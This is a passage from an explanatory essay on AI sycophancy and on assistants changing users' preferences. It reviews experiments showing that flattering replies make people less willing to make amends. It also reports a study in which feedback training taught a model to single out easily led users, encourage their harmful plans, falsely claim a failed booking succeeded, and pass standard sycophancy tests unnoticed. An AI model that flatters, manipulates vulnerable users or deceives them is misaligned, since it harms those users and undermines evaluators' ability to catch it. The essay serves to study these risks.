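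The models also endorsed 51% of the actions in a set of Reddit posts and 47% of those in a set of statements about harmful or irresponsible acts. The figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it mixes different kinds of comparison. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had picked posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the harmful acts had no human replies to compare against.

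These rates leave out replies that took no explicit stand, which made up more than half of every model's replies to the advice requests and about two thirds of the human replies. Counting those, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of replies and humans in about 12%. It is therefore safer to say that the models endorsed users about twice as often as humans did than to cite a 49-point difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

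Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which most people thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight turns. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones.

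| | Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's tone | Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's supposed author | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dilemma, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

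People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A system that learns from approval would treat these responses as evidence that it had inferred their preferences correctly. Their comments wouldn't have corrected it either, because in the live chat, 7% of those who had used the sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% for the critical model.

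The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and this made no significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour. This suggests that the harm came from the agreement rather than the friendly tone, which is encouraging if Ana wants gentle wording, as in reading (a).

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. In the live chat, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so feeling more in the right was not always a mistake. Participants answered straight after reading or chatting, so the results don't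 show whether they later apologized or returned to the model.

The experiments measured changes in people's views of a conflict, not in their taste for agreement. Two other studies measured something closer to that taste. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they hadn't chosen the AI at first. They made the new choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and found the effect its title describes. If the same happens with feedback on writing, a year of flattering critiques could make Ana enjoy her writing group less, and she might then rely more on the assistant.

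A developer could measure such a change directly by randomly assigning new users to receive either frank or warm critiques for a few weeks, then offering both groups the same choices. If the groups chose differently, the assistant would have changed what they liked.

### Learning whom to flatter

A model can also learn which users respond to harmful agreement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

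When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. Depending on the setting, it encouraged bad decisions, agreed with extreme political views or claimed that a failed booking had succeeded.

In a more realistic version, only some of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded bad advice, and their background descriptions suggested that they were easily led or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect was almost as strong when they made up only 2% of all users, the smallest share reported. The model could also learn to single them out when the descriptions of the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

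Good feedback from the other 98% of users didn't prevent this, because they never received the harmful replies and so never marked them down. The model could get the highest total reward by treating the two groups differently. This is personalization in the sense used here, though nobody asked for it and the system had no separate reward model for each user. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in systems that do train one for each user.

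Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of theirs. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about it.

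The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any commercial assistant has learned it. The researchers built the susceptible users to reward bad advice, and real people may do so less consistently. Harmful behaviour also emerged in another model family, Gemma-2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. There appears to have been no independent replication as of December 2026. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tests 15 models for manipulation aimed at vulnerable users, but it does not repeat the training experiment.

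### Which self should judge the change?

Suppose Ana used to want frank critiques and, after a year with the assistant, wants praise. Whether the assistant has served her well depends on which preference counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

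The usual mathematical model of an AI system's task has one fixed reward function, which scores each step, and the system tries to maximize the total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind θ, which the system's own actions can change:

total = Σ R_θ(what happens at step t)

Calculating this total requires choosing which θ to use at each step. The paper compares eight ways of choosing and finds problems with all of them.

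Designers could judge the system by the preferences the person had at the start, so that it gains nothing by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets. Original preferences can also be bad. If someone starts therapy attached to unhealthy ways of thinking, a chatbot that sticks to his first preferences will defend them against his later doubts.

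The opposite choice is to trust the later self, who has more experience. But a system can then do well by changing people until they approve of what it did. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the assistant shows them to him, he will become a believer and be glad it did. If his final preferences are the standard, the assistant should convert him.

Scoring each step by what Bob wants at that moment doesn't protect him either. In the paper's example, the first conspiracy theory scores -100, because he still objects to it, and each later one scores +100. By the third step the total is +100, and converting him becomes the highest-scoring policy. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it could still choose clickbait, which people enjoy briefly before it makes them trust the site less.

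Ana's reflective preference, the one she would still endorse later when informed and unhurried, rules out many passing impulses, but it depends on the standards she already has. After a year of frank critiques, she might calmly conclude that frankness made her a better writer, while after a year of praise she might just as calmly conclude that praise kept her motivated to write. She could know all the facts about critiques in either case and still reach a different view of what matters. Asking her again after a week, the practical test of reflective preference described earlier, has the same limitation if the assistant has already changed her standards. The test works best early on, or when she has recently had both kinds of critique.

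Someone could instead pick one set of preferences as correct, but they would be making the value judgment for her. Derek's case is also a problem for this approach, because even if his wish to be a poet is the one he endorses on reflection, acting on it turns him into someone who rejects it.

Another answer is to allow any change that doesn't come from undue influence, but it is hard to define "undue" without already knowing which changes are good. One version forbids the system from making a person's preferences develop differently than they would have without it. That would rule out a tutor who gave a student a love of algebra. It also assumes that changes in preferences are harmless when they happen without the system, though people can pick up bad habits on their own.

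Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious alternative. The system may influence someone only if every preference she could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Suppose these are the values of three critiques to two possible versions of Ana, with no critique at all counting as 0:

| Critique | Ana who values frankness | Ana who values praise |
|---|---|---|
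| Blunt list of faults | 8 | −3 |
| Praise only | −2 | 8 |
| Gentle list of faults | 6 | 2 |

Only the gentle list passes, because each of the other two critiques would leave one version of Ana worse off than no critique. But if the version of Ana who values praise would rather get no critique than hear about any fault, all three fail and the assistant can only stay silent. Doing nothing is also the only policy that passes in Bob's case, because the two versions of him want opposite things.

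### Teachers and friends

People change one another's tastes all the time, and we are often grateful for it. A good writing teacher may leave Ana unable to enjoy the clichés she used to love, and a friend may talk her into reading poetry. If changing someone's preferences were wrong in itself, the teacher and the friend would both be doing wrong. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and note that influence may be the main benefit of a tutor or therapist.

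They also point out that the mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's example would have the same numbers if the assistant were introducing him to opera, which he expected to hate and came to love. Most people would see nothing sinister in that. The difference depends on facts the numbers don't include, such as whether he became better informed and whether he could have said no.

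I don't think this reply excuses an assistant that learns from approval, because a good teacher has aims besides being liked. A teacher whose pay depended on applause after every lesson would have a reason to make students want easier lessons. Training on approval creates the same incentive, and the simulated experiments show that a model can respond to it by picking out the people easiest to lead. Ana can also check her teacher's reasons against the page and show the same story to someone else.

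An assistant can do some of this. It can explain why it thinks an ending fails, keep offering some frank critiques, and record what Ana asked for at the beginning. If, a year later, she no longer wants to hear about faults, it can remind her that she once did and show her one critique of each kind before she decides. She would still make the decision, but she would know what she had wanted earlier.
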